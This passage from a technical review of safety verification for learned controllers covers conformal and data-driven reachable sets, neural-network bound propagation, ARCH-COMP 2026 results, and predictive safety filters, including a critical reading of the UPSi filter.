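$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Ma and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With 2,000 starts, the square root is about 0.03, so if every start passes, the bound is $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 0.83. Even in this best case, about one run in six could fail. Unlimited verification runs would only raise the bound to 0.855. A higher guarantee requires a smaller $\alpha$, which makes the tubes wider and verification harder. Calibration data also limit the horizon. If the analyst splits $\alpha = 0.1$ evenly over the steps with a union bound, 1,000 calibration runs can cover at most 100 steps.

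The theorem also assumes coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ from *every* fixed start, but calibration on random starts provides this coverage only on average over them. Each start normally appears only once in the calibration data, so the data cannot establish the stronger property without further assumptions. In addition, the condition as printed is that the predicted tube avoids the unsafe states, whereas the argument depends on the true run staying inside its tube.

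Average coverage gives a weaker guarantee than per-start coverage. Let $p$ be the share of starts that pass verification. With per-start coverage, at least $p(1-\alpha)$ of all runs are both verified and covered. With average coverage, all the misses might fall on verified starts, so the guaranteed share is only $p - \alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, both expressions give about 0.87 at $p = 0.97$, and the ceiling of 0.83 still holds. The guarantee falls from 0.45 to 0.40 at $p = 0.5$, and from 0.09 to zero at $p = 0.1$. The strongest results are therefore nearly unaffected, while guarantees near the end of the verified horizon, where fewer starts pass, lose more.

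### Estimating reachable sets from sampled runs

An analyst who only wants to know where one controller can take the system doesn't need a model. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, fit one set per time step directly to recorded runs, using balls, ellipsoids or zonotopes (a type of symmetric polytope). Their method minimises the total size of the sets plus a penalty for runs that fall outside them, so it can leave out a few outliers.

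The guarantee bounds, with a chosen confidence, the probability that a new run leaves the sets at any step up to the horizon. The bound depends on how many recorded runs influenced the sets. If a handful of runs out of 1,000 determined the sets, most of the others could have been different without changing the sets, and a new run will probably stay inside them too. The runs have to be independent, but the steps within them do not, and the disturbance may be unbounded. In simulations with 25 steps and 500 or 1,000 runs, the observed rate of runs leaving the sets was always below the bound.

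Pantazis and Chong also bound the miss probability when the distribution of runs changes. They enlarge each recorded run by a radius $R$ before fitting the sets. If the new distribution is within a *Wasserstein distance* $\tilde\mu$ of the old one, the bound rises by $\tilde\mu/R$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the old runs would have to move to match the new ones. For example, a distance of 0.01 with $R = 0.1$ adds ten percentage points. A larger $R$ reduces this increase but produces larger sets.

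Like other forward reachable sets, these cover only one controller, so an analyst cannot use them to compute a kernel.

### Invariant sets that hold with a stated probability

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from each of which some strategy for choosing actions keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, rather than with certainty. They assume a *linear MDP*, in which the transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features of the state and action. The dynamics can be nonlinear, but the analyst has to know the right features.

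The computation works backward, like the procedure for the robust kernel. It starts with a candidate set and assigns the value 1 to every state in it. At each earlier step, it uses regression to estimate the expected value after each action, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and gives each state the value of its best action. After $N$ steps, it keeps the states whose value is at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the margins are valid, these values do not overstate the true probability of staying in the set. This guarantee requires separate, independent data for each backward step.

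The guarantee applies to a candidate set chosen in advance. But to find a set that reproduces itself, the procedure has to run repeatedly, each time on the set from the previous round. If every round uses the same data, the search can settle on a set that looks safe only because of chance errors in those data, just as one of ten unsafe actions may pass a test by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find the set and a new one to certify it. The controller that collects the new data must not depend on the results of the search, and each later update needs new certification data or a statistical correction.

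A test of the method used a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The computed set served as a shield that replaced unsafe actions while the controller was learning. With each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the number of runs without a safety violation from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the car needs speed to climb and the shield limits it.

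These results are evidence that the shield works, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. In the experiments, the statistical margin was tuned rather than set to the value the theory requires. The linear assumption also cannot hold exactly. Because the car's motion is deterministic, the assumption requires a separate feature for each possible next state, but the experiment used 108 features for a continuous range of states.

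## Computing forward reachable sets of learned models and controllers

The forward calculation from the start of this report checks a finished controller $\pi$ by following a starting set $R_0$ step by step and testing each new set against the failure set. With a set-valued map $F$, each step collects all the possible next states under the controller's actions. The software then encloses them in a shape that a computer can store, such as a box, so each computed set is an over-approximation:

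$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \bigcup_{s \in R_k} F(s,\pi(s)).$$

Reachable sets can rarely be computed exactly. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state.

### What an enclosure can prove

If none of the computed sets touches the failure set, no run can fail within the horizon, because the computed sets contain every state the system can reach in that time. If one of them touches the failure set, the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never reaches. The analyst then cannot tell whether the system is safe and has to compute tighter sets.

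Proving that a system is unsafe requires an actual run that fails. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verification tool CORA looks for one by simulating random runs. Simulations contain numerical errors, so CORA then encloses the failing run in small sets. If one of these sets lies entirely outside the permitted states, the failure is proven.

A proof for 50 steps does not normally rule out a failure at step 51. But if a computed set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, and $F$ and the controller do not change over time, then every state in that union leads back into it and the system stays there forever.

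For the scalar system from earlier, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.2$, suppose the controller is $u = -0.5x$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$. From $|x| \le 1$, the next state is $0.7x + w$, so $|x'| \le 0.9$. Since $[-0.9, 0.9]$ lies inside the starting interval, computing one step is enough to prove safety for all time.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

In a linear system, each step multiplies the current set by a matrix and adds the set of possible disturbances. The sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. The shape used to represent the sets determines which of these operations the software can carry out exactly. Althoff and colleagues compare shapes on this basis, and the following table draws on their comparison.

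| Shape | Exact under any matrix | Exact when adding two sets | Exact when intersecting | Numbers stored for $n$ variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | No | Yes | Yes | $2n$ |
| Ellipsoid | Yes | No | No | $n(n+3)/2$ |
| Zonotope | Yes | Yes | No | $n(p+1)$ |

A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, its *generators*, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. To add two zonotopes, the software adds their centres and joins their lists of generators, so the list grows each time a disturbance is added. With 12 state variables, a starting box and a box-shaped disturbance have 12 generators each, and after 100 steps the reachable set has 1,212. Software usually shortens the list by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one, which makes the set larger than necessary.

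The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the software has to enclose it in a new one. If a positive definite matrix $A$ describes the ellipsoid $\{x : x^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}x \le 1\}$ and $B$ describes another, their sum lies inside the ellipsoid with matrix

$$C = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)A + (1 + \beta)B$$

for any $\beta > 0$. To see why, pick a direction and let $a$ and $b$ be how far the two ellipsoids extend in it. Their sum extends $a + b$. The new ellipsoid extends the square root of $a^2 + b^2 + a^2/\beta + \beta b^2$, which is at least $a + b$ because $a^2/\beta + \beta b^2 \ge 2ab$.

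Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}A/\operatorname{tr}B}$, where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, minimises the trace of $C$. Suppose one ellipse extends 1 horizontally and 0.2 vertically, and the other 0.2 horizontally and 1 vertically. Then $\beta = 1$, and $C$ describes a circle of radius 1.44. The true sum also extends 1.44 along the diagonals, but only 1.2 along the axes.

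In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use this rule to carry a learned model's uncertainty forward. Their model combines known equations with a Gaussian process for the unknown part. At each step, they pass the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the known equations, then add a second ellipsoid that covers the Gaussian-process band, the linearisation error and the variation of the unknown part across the set. The bound on the linearisation error grows with the square of the current ellipsoid's radius, so wider sets grow faster.

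### How computed sets grow too large

Repeated enclosure can make the sets grow even when the system does not spread out at all. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin, starting from the square $|x| \le 1$, $|y| \le 1$. After one step, the square stands on a corner that is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, so the new box has half-width $\sqrt{2}$. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that the system cannot reach. Over ten steps, the width grows by a factor of

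$$(\sqrt{2})^{10} = 32.$$

The true set never grows. After ten steps it has turned through 450 degrees and coincides with the original square, while the computed box has 1,024 times the square's area. This growth of the computed box is called the *wrapping effect*. Zonotopes avoid it here because they can represent a rotated square exactly.

Shorter steps make the wrapping effect worse in this example. A 45-degree turn makes the box 1.41 times as wide if computed in one step, but 2.07 times as wide if computed in ten steps of 4.5 degrees, because the software encloses the set in a new box after each step. For linear systems whose equations do not change over time, Althoff and colleagues describe a way to reorder the calculation so that it never applies the matrix to an enlarged set.

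Computed sets also grow when software treats related quantities as independent. Let the next state be $x + u$, with $u = -0.5x$ and $|x| \le 1$. The next state is $0.5x$, so the true half-width is 0.5. If the software stores only the ranges $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 0.5$, it must include the pair $x = 1$, $u = 0.5$, even though the controller outputs $u = -0.5$ at $x = 1$. The computed half-width is therefore 1.5.

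With this mistake, the one-step proof of safety fails for the scalar system with disturbances. The computed half-widths are 1.9, 3.4, 5.3, 7.6 and 10.3, so the interval crosses the failure limit of 10 at the fifth step, although the true state never leaves $[-1, 1]$. Writing $x$ and $u$ in terms of the same variable removes the excess. With $x = z$ and $u = -0.5z$, the sum $x + u$ is $0.5z$.

### Passing bounds through a neural network

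When the controller is a neural network, the software must first bound its actions. The network is made of layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, often the *ReLU*, $\max(0,z)$. The simplest method, *interval propagation*, computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the second layer, and continues to the output.

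A network with two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0,x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,-x)$, and the output $u = -0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$ computes $-0.5x$ exactly. For $|x| \le 1$, both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives $|u| \le 0.5$. This range is correct, but it loses the dependence of $u$ on $x$, so the next state again gets a half-width of 1.5.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps part of this dependence by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, one valid choice is

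$$0.5z \le \max(0,z) \le 0.5z + 0.5.$$

The software inserts these bounds into the formula for $u$, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight. This gives

$$-0.5x - 0.25 \le u \le -0.5x + 0.25.$$

The next state $x + u$ therefore lies within 0.25 of $0.5x$, which gives the computed next set a half-width of 0.75. The linear bounds allow a wider range for $u$ than the interval does, with values up to 0.75, but they still halve the width of the next set because they account for the controller pushing against the state.

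In a deeper network, the order of the calculation affects how tight the bounds are. CROWN, a widely used method, starts at the output and substitutes the bounds backward, layer by layer, until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the input. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, explain that this often gives much tighter bounds than working forward, which approximates each layer without regard to the later ones.

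### Splitting the starting set

A ReLU needs approximating only if its input can be both positive and negative. In the two-neuron network, splitting the starting interval into $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$ makes the linear bounds exact, because each neuron is then either off or linear throughout each half. The two results together have the true half-width of 0.5. The split also reduces the half-width from interval propagation from 1.5 to 1, but that method still doesn't account for how $u$ depends on $x$.

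As with a grid, the number of starting sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, so halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 sets. Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, checked neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. A single starting box was too coarse to prove safety, so they divided it into 198,764 boxes and bisected those they could not prove safe. This proved safety for 90.3% of the starting set and left 9.7% undecided.

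Another option is to bound several steps in one calculation, which requires fewer intermediate enclosures. In the rotation example, bounding all ten steps together gives back the original square. But Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, notes that these calculations become very difficult over long horizons. His method, CARV, refines the sets only as needed to prove the safety constraints and limits how many steps one calculation may span. On a ground robot with three state variables, CARV proved safety in 9 seconds, while splitting took 540 seconds. On a quadrotor with six state variables, CARV took 32 seconds, and none of the three competing methods succeeded.

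### Parallel differentiable reachability

Shen and Chou designed their tool, DiffReach, to compute many reachable sets at once on a graphics processor. It writes each set as

$$c + Az + I,$$

where $c$ is the centre, $z$ ranges over a fixed box, the matrix $A$ records how the state variables depend on $z$, and the interval $I$ covers the remaining error. Because these arrays keep the same size at every step, the processor can handle many sets in parallel. CROWN supplies bounds in the same form for neural networks, so the link between state and action survives from one step to the next. For systems in continuous time, DiffReach also encloses the motion between steps.

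Shen and Chou say that earlier combinations of these techniques, including the tool CROWN-Reach, typically reduce the sets to intervals before passing them to the network. But according to the competition report, CROWN-Reach combines the two kinds of bounds symbolically, so their method's advantage on this point may be smaller than they suggest.

DiffReach is also *differentiable*, meaning it can calculate how a small change in the network's weights or the planned actions would alter the size of the reachable sets. Shen and Chou used this to train networks with a penalty on wide sets. The resulting models and controllers had much tighter sets and performed only slightly worse at their ordinary tasks.

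In a test on 128 random starting sets over ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than running CROWN jointly across all the steps, and its sets were only slightly looser. Further tests on larger systems compared its sets with 100,000 simulated samples:

| System | State variables | Simulated time | Computing time | Width relative to samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 0.20 s | 1.37 (average over positions) |
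| Ten-joint arm, no splitting | 40 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 (hand position) |
| Ten-joint arm, 512 splits | 40 | 1 s | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 (hand position) |

Samples cannot cover more than the true reachable set, so these ratios overstate the excess if anything.

The reachable sets became much looser over longer horizons. For a continuous-time quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the computed trajectories had sets of infinite volume at five times the original horizon. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced this to 24%, and reduced the median volume among the finite cases from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume. For a learned discrete-time model, the volume ratio stayed below 1.9 at every horizon, but the model's state included only the quadrotor's three position coordinates.

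Shen and Chou state that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. To cover the physical machine, the analyst has to add a model-error bound at each step, which Shen and Chou suggest obtaining with conformal prediction.

### Current limits in closed-loop verification

The annual ARCH competition tests software on control loops that combine a neural-network controller with known equations of motion. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows selected times to a complete proof for each of the three tools that modelled the controller as specified.

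| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. The spacecraft docking benchmark has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but no tool proved it safe for the required 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, which limits speed according to distance. In another benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart, acting 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four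 state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

The size of the starting set also affects how hard verification is. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach could prove the same controller correct only from ranges one hundredth as wide. DiffReach's 72-variable result started from perturbations of 0.05 and covered two seconds, whereas the competition used perturbations of 0.4 and five seconds.

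The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the first.

The networks are still small, with at most five hidden layers and no more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues also report that the returning tools could prove or refute almost exactly the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

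The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of holding each action until its next update. On a single pendulum, it found a violation where the other three tools proved safety. A safety proof for one update schedule therefore does not establish safety under another.

A point-valued map can miss unsafe behavior, as an aircraft benchmark shows. After each instruction from the network, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the specification requires safety for every choice. The tools simplified the problem by using one of two fixed rules: the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the first rule and found a violation under the second. At 19.5 feet per second, they proved safety under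 both. Those two proofs still don't establish the full specification, because the pilot could mix accelerations in ways that neither rule covers.

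## Feasible sets of planners and safety filters

Reachable sets are also useful while a machine is running. A controller that computes them at every step can choose its next action by looking a few steps ahead, without a stored map of the safe states. The standard method is *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a planner repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Find a plan for the next $N$ steps such that every predicted set avoids the failure set and the last one lies inside a *terminal set*.
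3. Apply the first action of the plan.
4. Start again from the new state.

The terminal set $S_T$ contains no failure states, and a known controller $\kappa$ keeps the system inside it, so $F(s,\kappa(s)) \subseteq S_T$ for every $s$ in $S_T$. For a drone, $S_T$ might be a small region around a steady hover. Finding such a set is usually much easier than computing the robust kernel.

Among the plans that meet these conditions, an ordinary MPC planner picks the one that minimizes an objective such as time or fuel use. A *predictive safety filter* keeps the conditions but changes the objective. Another controller, often one that is still learning, proposes an action $a$, and the filter picks the plan whose first action is closest to $a$. If an admissible plan starts with $a$, the filter passes $a$ through unchanged.

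The scalar system from earlier, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|u| \le 1$ and $|w| \le 0.2$, shows how this works with $N = 1$ and the terminal set $[-4, 4]$. At $x = 2$, the filter accepts every action. At $x = 3.9$, the proposal $u = 0$ could lead to 4.88, so the filter replaces it with $-0.88$, the nearest action that keeps every possible next state at or below 4.

### The feasible set

A plan $p = (\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{N-1})$ gives an action for every state that could occur at each step. Its predicted sets $R_0 = \{s\}, R_1, \dots, R_N$ are the forward reachable sets from $s$ when the controller uses $\pi_k$ at step $k$.

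Let $Z_N$ contain every combination $(s,p)$ for which $R_0, \dots, R_{N-1}$ avoid the failure set and $R_N \subseteq S_T$. The *feasible set* is the projection of $Z_N$ onto the state space:

$$X_N = \{s : (s,p) \in Z_N \text{ for some } p\}.$$

Here the projection drops a whole plan instead of a single action. When $N = 1$ and a terminal set replaces the current set of states, this computation is one round of the remove-and-project procedure.

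A plan has to end in a terminal set because a planner without one can find plans at states where it cannot guarantee safety. For example, if a planner for the scalar system looks five steps ahead and requires only that $|x| \le 10$, its feasible set has half-width 6.41, the same as after five rounds of removing unsafe pairs. At $x = 6$ it finds a plan. If the disturbance stays at $+0.2$, the state moves to 6.4, where the planner finds another plan, and then to 6.88, where it finds none. The planner could not guarantee safety even at 6, because every state with $|x| > 4$ lies outside the robust kernel.

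### Why a feasible state stays feasible

Suppose the current state $s$ is feasible, with the plan $(\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{N-1})$ and predicted sets $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The planner applies $\pi_0(s)$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$. We need to show that $s'$ is feasible too.

By containment, $s'$ lies in $F(s,\pi_0(s))$, which is $R_1$. From there, the controller can follow the rest of the old plan. Since $s'$ is only one member of $R_1$, the new predicted sets lie inside $R_2, \dots, R_N$, so they avoid the failure set and reach $S_T$ after $N-1$ steps. The new plan still needs one more step, and the terminal controller $\kappa$ supplies it without leaving $S_T$. The plan

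$$(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{N-1}, \kappa)$$

is therefore admissible at $s'$, and the argument can repeat forever.

Without containment, $s'$ could lie outside $R_1$, where the old plan's guarantees would not apply. The old plan would also run out after $N-1$ steps if there were no terminal set, as happened at 6.88.

The proof implies that the feasible set always lies inside the robust kernel, so a planner can be safe without computing the kernel. It also implies that lengthening the horizon never removes feasible states, since we can always append $\kappa$ to a plan. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can use the rest of the previous plan, which is still safe.

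That fallback also matters when the predicted sets are over-approximations. The proof assumes that a smaller starting set gives smaller predicted sets, but an enclosure recomputed around the new state may extend outside the old one. The planner could then report that no plan exists, even though the old plan is still safe to follow.

Retraining the model can cause a similar problem. Every old plan stays admissible if the new map $F$ gives smaller sets everywhere, but if it gives larger sets in some regions, some states that were feasible may no longer be.

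### Fixed plans and plans that react

The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which the controller would apply whatever happens. In the scalar system, the disturbances then spread the predicted state over an interval of half-width

$$0.2\,(1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^{N-1}) = 1.2^N - 1.$$

To fit inside $[-4, 4]$, this interval must have its centre within $5 - 1.2^N$ of zero. Full correction at every step can move the centre by $1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^{N-1} = 5(1.2^N - 1)$. A state $x$ is therefore feasible if

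$$1.2^N |x| \le (5 - 1.2^N) + 5(1.2^N - 1) = 4 \times 1.2^N,$$

which means $|x| \le 4$. But this works only while the spread itself fits inside the terminal set. At $N = 8$ the spread is 3.30, and at $N = 9$ it is 4.16. Extending the horizon by one step therefore takes the feasible set from the whole kernel to nothing, although the system is no harder to control.

The claim that a longer horizon never loses feasible states relied on appending $\kappa$, which reacts to the state and so cannot be part of a fixed sequence. So neither the claim nor the persistence proof covers planners that use only fixed sequences. In the scalar system, another fixed sequence always exists for horizons up to 8, but other systems may have none.

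If the plan can react, the rule $u = -x/4$ keeps the state in $[-4, 4]$, because from any $|x| \le 4$ the next state, $0.95x + w$, is also at most 4 in size. The feasible set is then $[-4, 4]$ for every $N$.

The horizon affects the size of the feasible set more when the terminal set is small. The table gives the half-width of the feasible set for the terminal sets $[-4, 4]$ and $[-1, 1]$.

| $N$ | Spread, fixed sequence | Terminal 4, fixed | Terminal 4, reactive | Terminal 1, fixed | Terminal 1, reactive |
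|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 4 | 4 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 4 | 4 | None | 2.55 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 4 | 4 | None | 3.30 |
| 9 | 4.16 | None | 4 | None | 3.42 |
| 20 | 37.3 | None | 4 | None | 3.92 |

With the smaller terminal set, fixed sequences never get beyond 2.26, while reactive plans approach the whole kernel as the horizon grows.

Planners often compromise by choosing a fixed sequence of actions and adding a simple feedback rule. Suppose the planned state is $z$ and the controller adds $-0.5(x - z)$ to each planned action. Deviations from the plan shrink by 30% per step before the next disturbance is added, so the spread never exceeds 0.67. The feedback can use up to a third of the action range, so the planned actions must leave that much free. In this example the feasible set is still $[-4, 4]$ for every $N$. In other systems a single feedback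 rule may exclude some states that a more flexible plan could handle.

### Enlarging the terminal set between runs

Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, plan over fully reactive policies. For a linear system, the planner can do this by checking every sequence of extreme disturbances, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon $N$. With two extremes per step, there are 512 sequences for $N = 9$ and about a million for $N = 20$. They therefore keep the horizon short and enlarge the terminal set after each run.

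After a run, the method collects every state that the system could have reached during the run under any disturbance, adds these to the states from earlier runs, and takes the convex hull of the whole collection. The hull is safe because actions can be averaged. If two states in the collection each have an action that keeps the system in the collection, then applying the average of those actions at the state halfway between them leads to the average of the two next states, whatever the disturbance, and that average lies in the hull. This argument requires linear dynamics and convex constraints.

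In the scalar system with the terminal set $[-1, 1]$ and a one-step horizon, the first run can start at 1.5. After that state is added to the terminal set, the next run can start at 1.92, and the one after that at 2.26. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the feasible set never shrinks from one run to the next, and that the worst-case cost from a given starting state never rises. Computing every state a run could have reached is hard, so their practical algorithm approximates the set from simulated runs with sampled disturbances.

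### Projection is not action correction

Papers on safety filters often describe a filter as "projecting" an action onto the safe set, meaning that it moves the action to the nearest safe one. This is called *action correction* here. Projection onto the state space instead gives the set of states that have at least one safe action. Correction is impossible at any state outside this set.

Action correction preserves safety, but it can make a learned policy worse than it needs to be. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the nearest safe action is generally not the best safe action.

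Take a vehicle with two motors that should run at the same speed, with actions $u_1$ and $u_2$ and a long-run cost of

$$Q = 10(u_1 - u_2)^2 + (u_1 + u_2 - 2)^2.$$

The best action is $(1, 1)$, which has zero cost. If safety requires $u_1 \le 0.5$, the nearest safe action is $(0.5, 1)$, which makes the vehicle turn and has a cost of 2.75. The best safe action slows both motors, to about $(0.5, 0.59)$, and has a cost of 0.91.

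For *Q-learning*, a method that learns the long-run cost of each state-action pair, Gros and colleagues recommend minimising the learned cost directly over the safe actions. The minimum over all actions may also not be meaningful, because the learned cost may be wrong for unsafe actions if the system never takes them. The learning updates must also choose the best next action from the safe ones only.

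Other methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that improves performance, but correction can cancel the effect of some of those changes. In the motor example, a policy that proposes $u_1 = 0.9$ and one that proposes $u_1 = 1$ both produce $u_1 = 0.5$, so the difference between them has no effect on the vehicle. Gros and colleagues multiply the policy's gradient by a matrix that accounts for this. When the safe set is a polytope, the matrix removes the directions that the active constraints block. They also evaluate performance under the corrected policy. If the constraints leave no freedom at a state, the gradient there is zero and that state does not contribute to the policy update.

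How much performance is lost without these remedies depends on the problem, and Gros and colleagues do not try to measure it.

### UPSi: a filter built on a neural-network ensemble

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a predictive safety filter for learned dynamics. Earlier predictive filters mostly relied on engineering models, which take expert knowledge to build, or on Gaussian processes, which become slow with large datasets. UPSi uses an ensemble of neural networks instead.

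#### The trusted region

Each network in the ensemble predicts an average next state and a variance for the noise around it. UPSi combines the predictions, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. It then separates uncertainty into the combined noise variance $\bar\Sigma$, which describes randomness in the system itself, and the disagreement $\hat\Sigma$, which measures how far apart the networks' average predictions are. Disagreement tends to be large where training data are scarce.

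UPSi trusts the model at a state-action pair if noise accounts for a large enough share of the total uncertainty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}\big) \ge \xi,$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables. For one variable and $\xi = 0.9$, the disagreement variance can be at most one ninth of the noise variance.

This test has some weaknesses. It is relative, so a noisy system can pass with a disagreement that would fail in a quiet one. It also averages over the state variables, so with 12 variables and $\xi = 0.9$, networks that disagree completely about one variable and agree perfectly about the other 11 would still pass with a score of $11/12$, or about 0.92. And networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

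The guarantee therefore needs further assumptions about the trusted region. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the average predictions there have negligible error and that the networks never underestimate the noise. These assumptions and a known bound on the size of the noise together ensure containment, but the networks' agreement does not prove that the assumptions hold.

#### The tube

To predict several steps ahead, UPSi surrounds the planned states with a tube of ellipsoids. It computes them much as Koller and colleagues do, with the ensemble's noise estimate in place of the Gaussian-process band, a feedback rule like the one above, and a separate ball for the error of the linear approximation. Without feedback, the ball has radius

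$$\frac{\ell}{2}r^2 + \ell_L\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r.$$

Here $r$ is the largest radius of the current ellipsoid, $\ell$ bounds how fast the slope of the dynamics can change, $\ell_L$ bounds how fast the noise level can change, and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ bounds the size of the noise before scaling. If the assumptions hold, the tube contains every state the real system can reach.

The filter then looks for a plan whose whole tube satisfies the constraints, stays in the trusted region and ends in the terminal set. The requirement to stay in the trusted region is the main difference from a standard predictive filter. Without it, the optimiser would tend to choose plans for which the model is wrongly optimistic.

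To keep the whole tube in the trusted region, the planner must keep the tube's centre some distance from the region's edge. The condition as printed multiplies the tube's radius by a Lipschitz constant for the trust score. If that constant is below 1, the required distance is too small and part of the tube can leave the trusted region. Using the full radius would fix this.

#### The growing terminal set

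UPSi starts with a controller that can keep the system in a small terminal set, and uses it to collect the first training data. When the filter later finds a successful plan, every state in the plan's tube has a safe route into the terminal set, so UPSi can add the whole tube to the set. This requires that retraining the model never shrinks the trusted region, which Frauenknecht and colleagues assume.

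Because storing and searching a growing collection of tubes is impractical, the software stores the starting states of successful plans, removes outliers and fits a convex polytope or an ellipsoid to the rest. The hull argument of Rosolia and Borrelli does not justify this step, because UPSi's systems are nonlinear. For example, if a drone has safe states on both sides of a pole, their convex hull contains the pole. Frauenknecht and colleagues call their method approximate and say users need to check it by hand.

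#### The persistence proof

UPSi's supplementary material, which may not have been peer reviewed, contains a proof that feasible states stay feasible. The proof follows the argument above, but also assumes that the terminal controller can keep a sufficiently small tube inside the terminal set and that the ellipsoids computed after replanning are no larger than the old ones. It concludes from this that the new tube lies inside the old one. But a smaller ellipsoid with a different centre can still extend outside the old one, so the proof would have to assume containment of the tubes directly.

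### What the UPSi experiments tested

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the full tube calculation on a simulated cart-pole. They trained five networks on data from 30,000 rollouts, chose one starting state and one plan, and simulated 100,000 runs with random noise. Every run stayed inside the predicted tube.

This is strong evidence for that start and plan. With no misses in 100,000 independent runs, the chance of a miss is below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. But the noise was random rather than worst-case, as in the drone races of Li and colleagues. The test also used the correct noise bound and Lipschitz constants, which engineers often don't know.

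The main experiments used a simplified filter on three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds each. A pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden range of angles, a cart-pole had to move one metre to the side while keeping its pole up, and a drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. The filter was compared with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based method with no trusted region.

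| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Horizon, UPSi (steps) | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Predicted outcomes inside UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps with no solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
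| Computing time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

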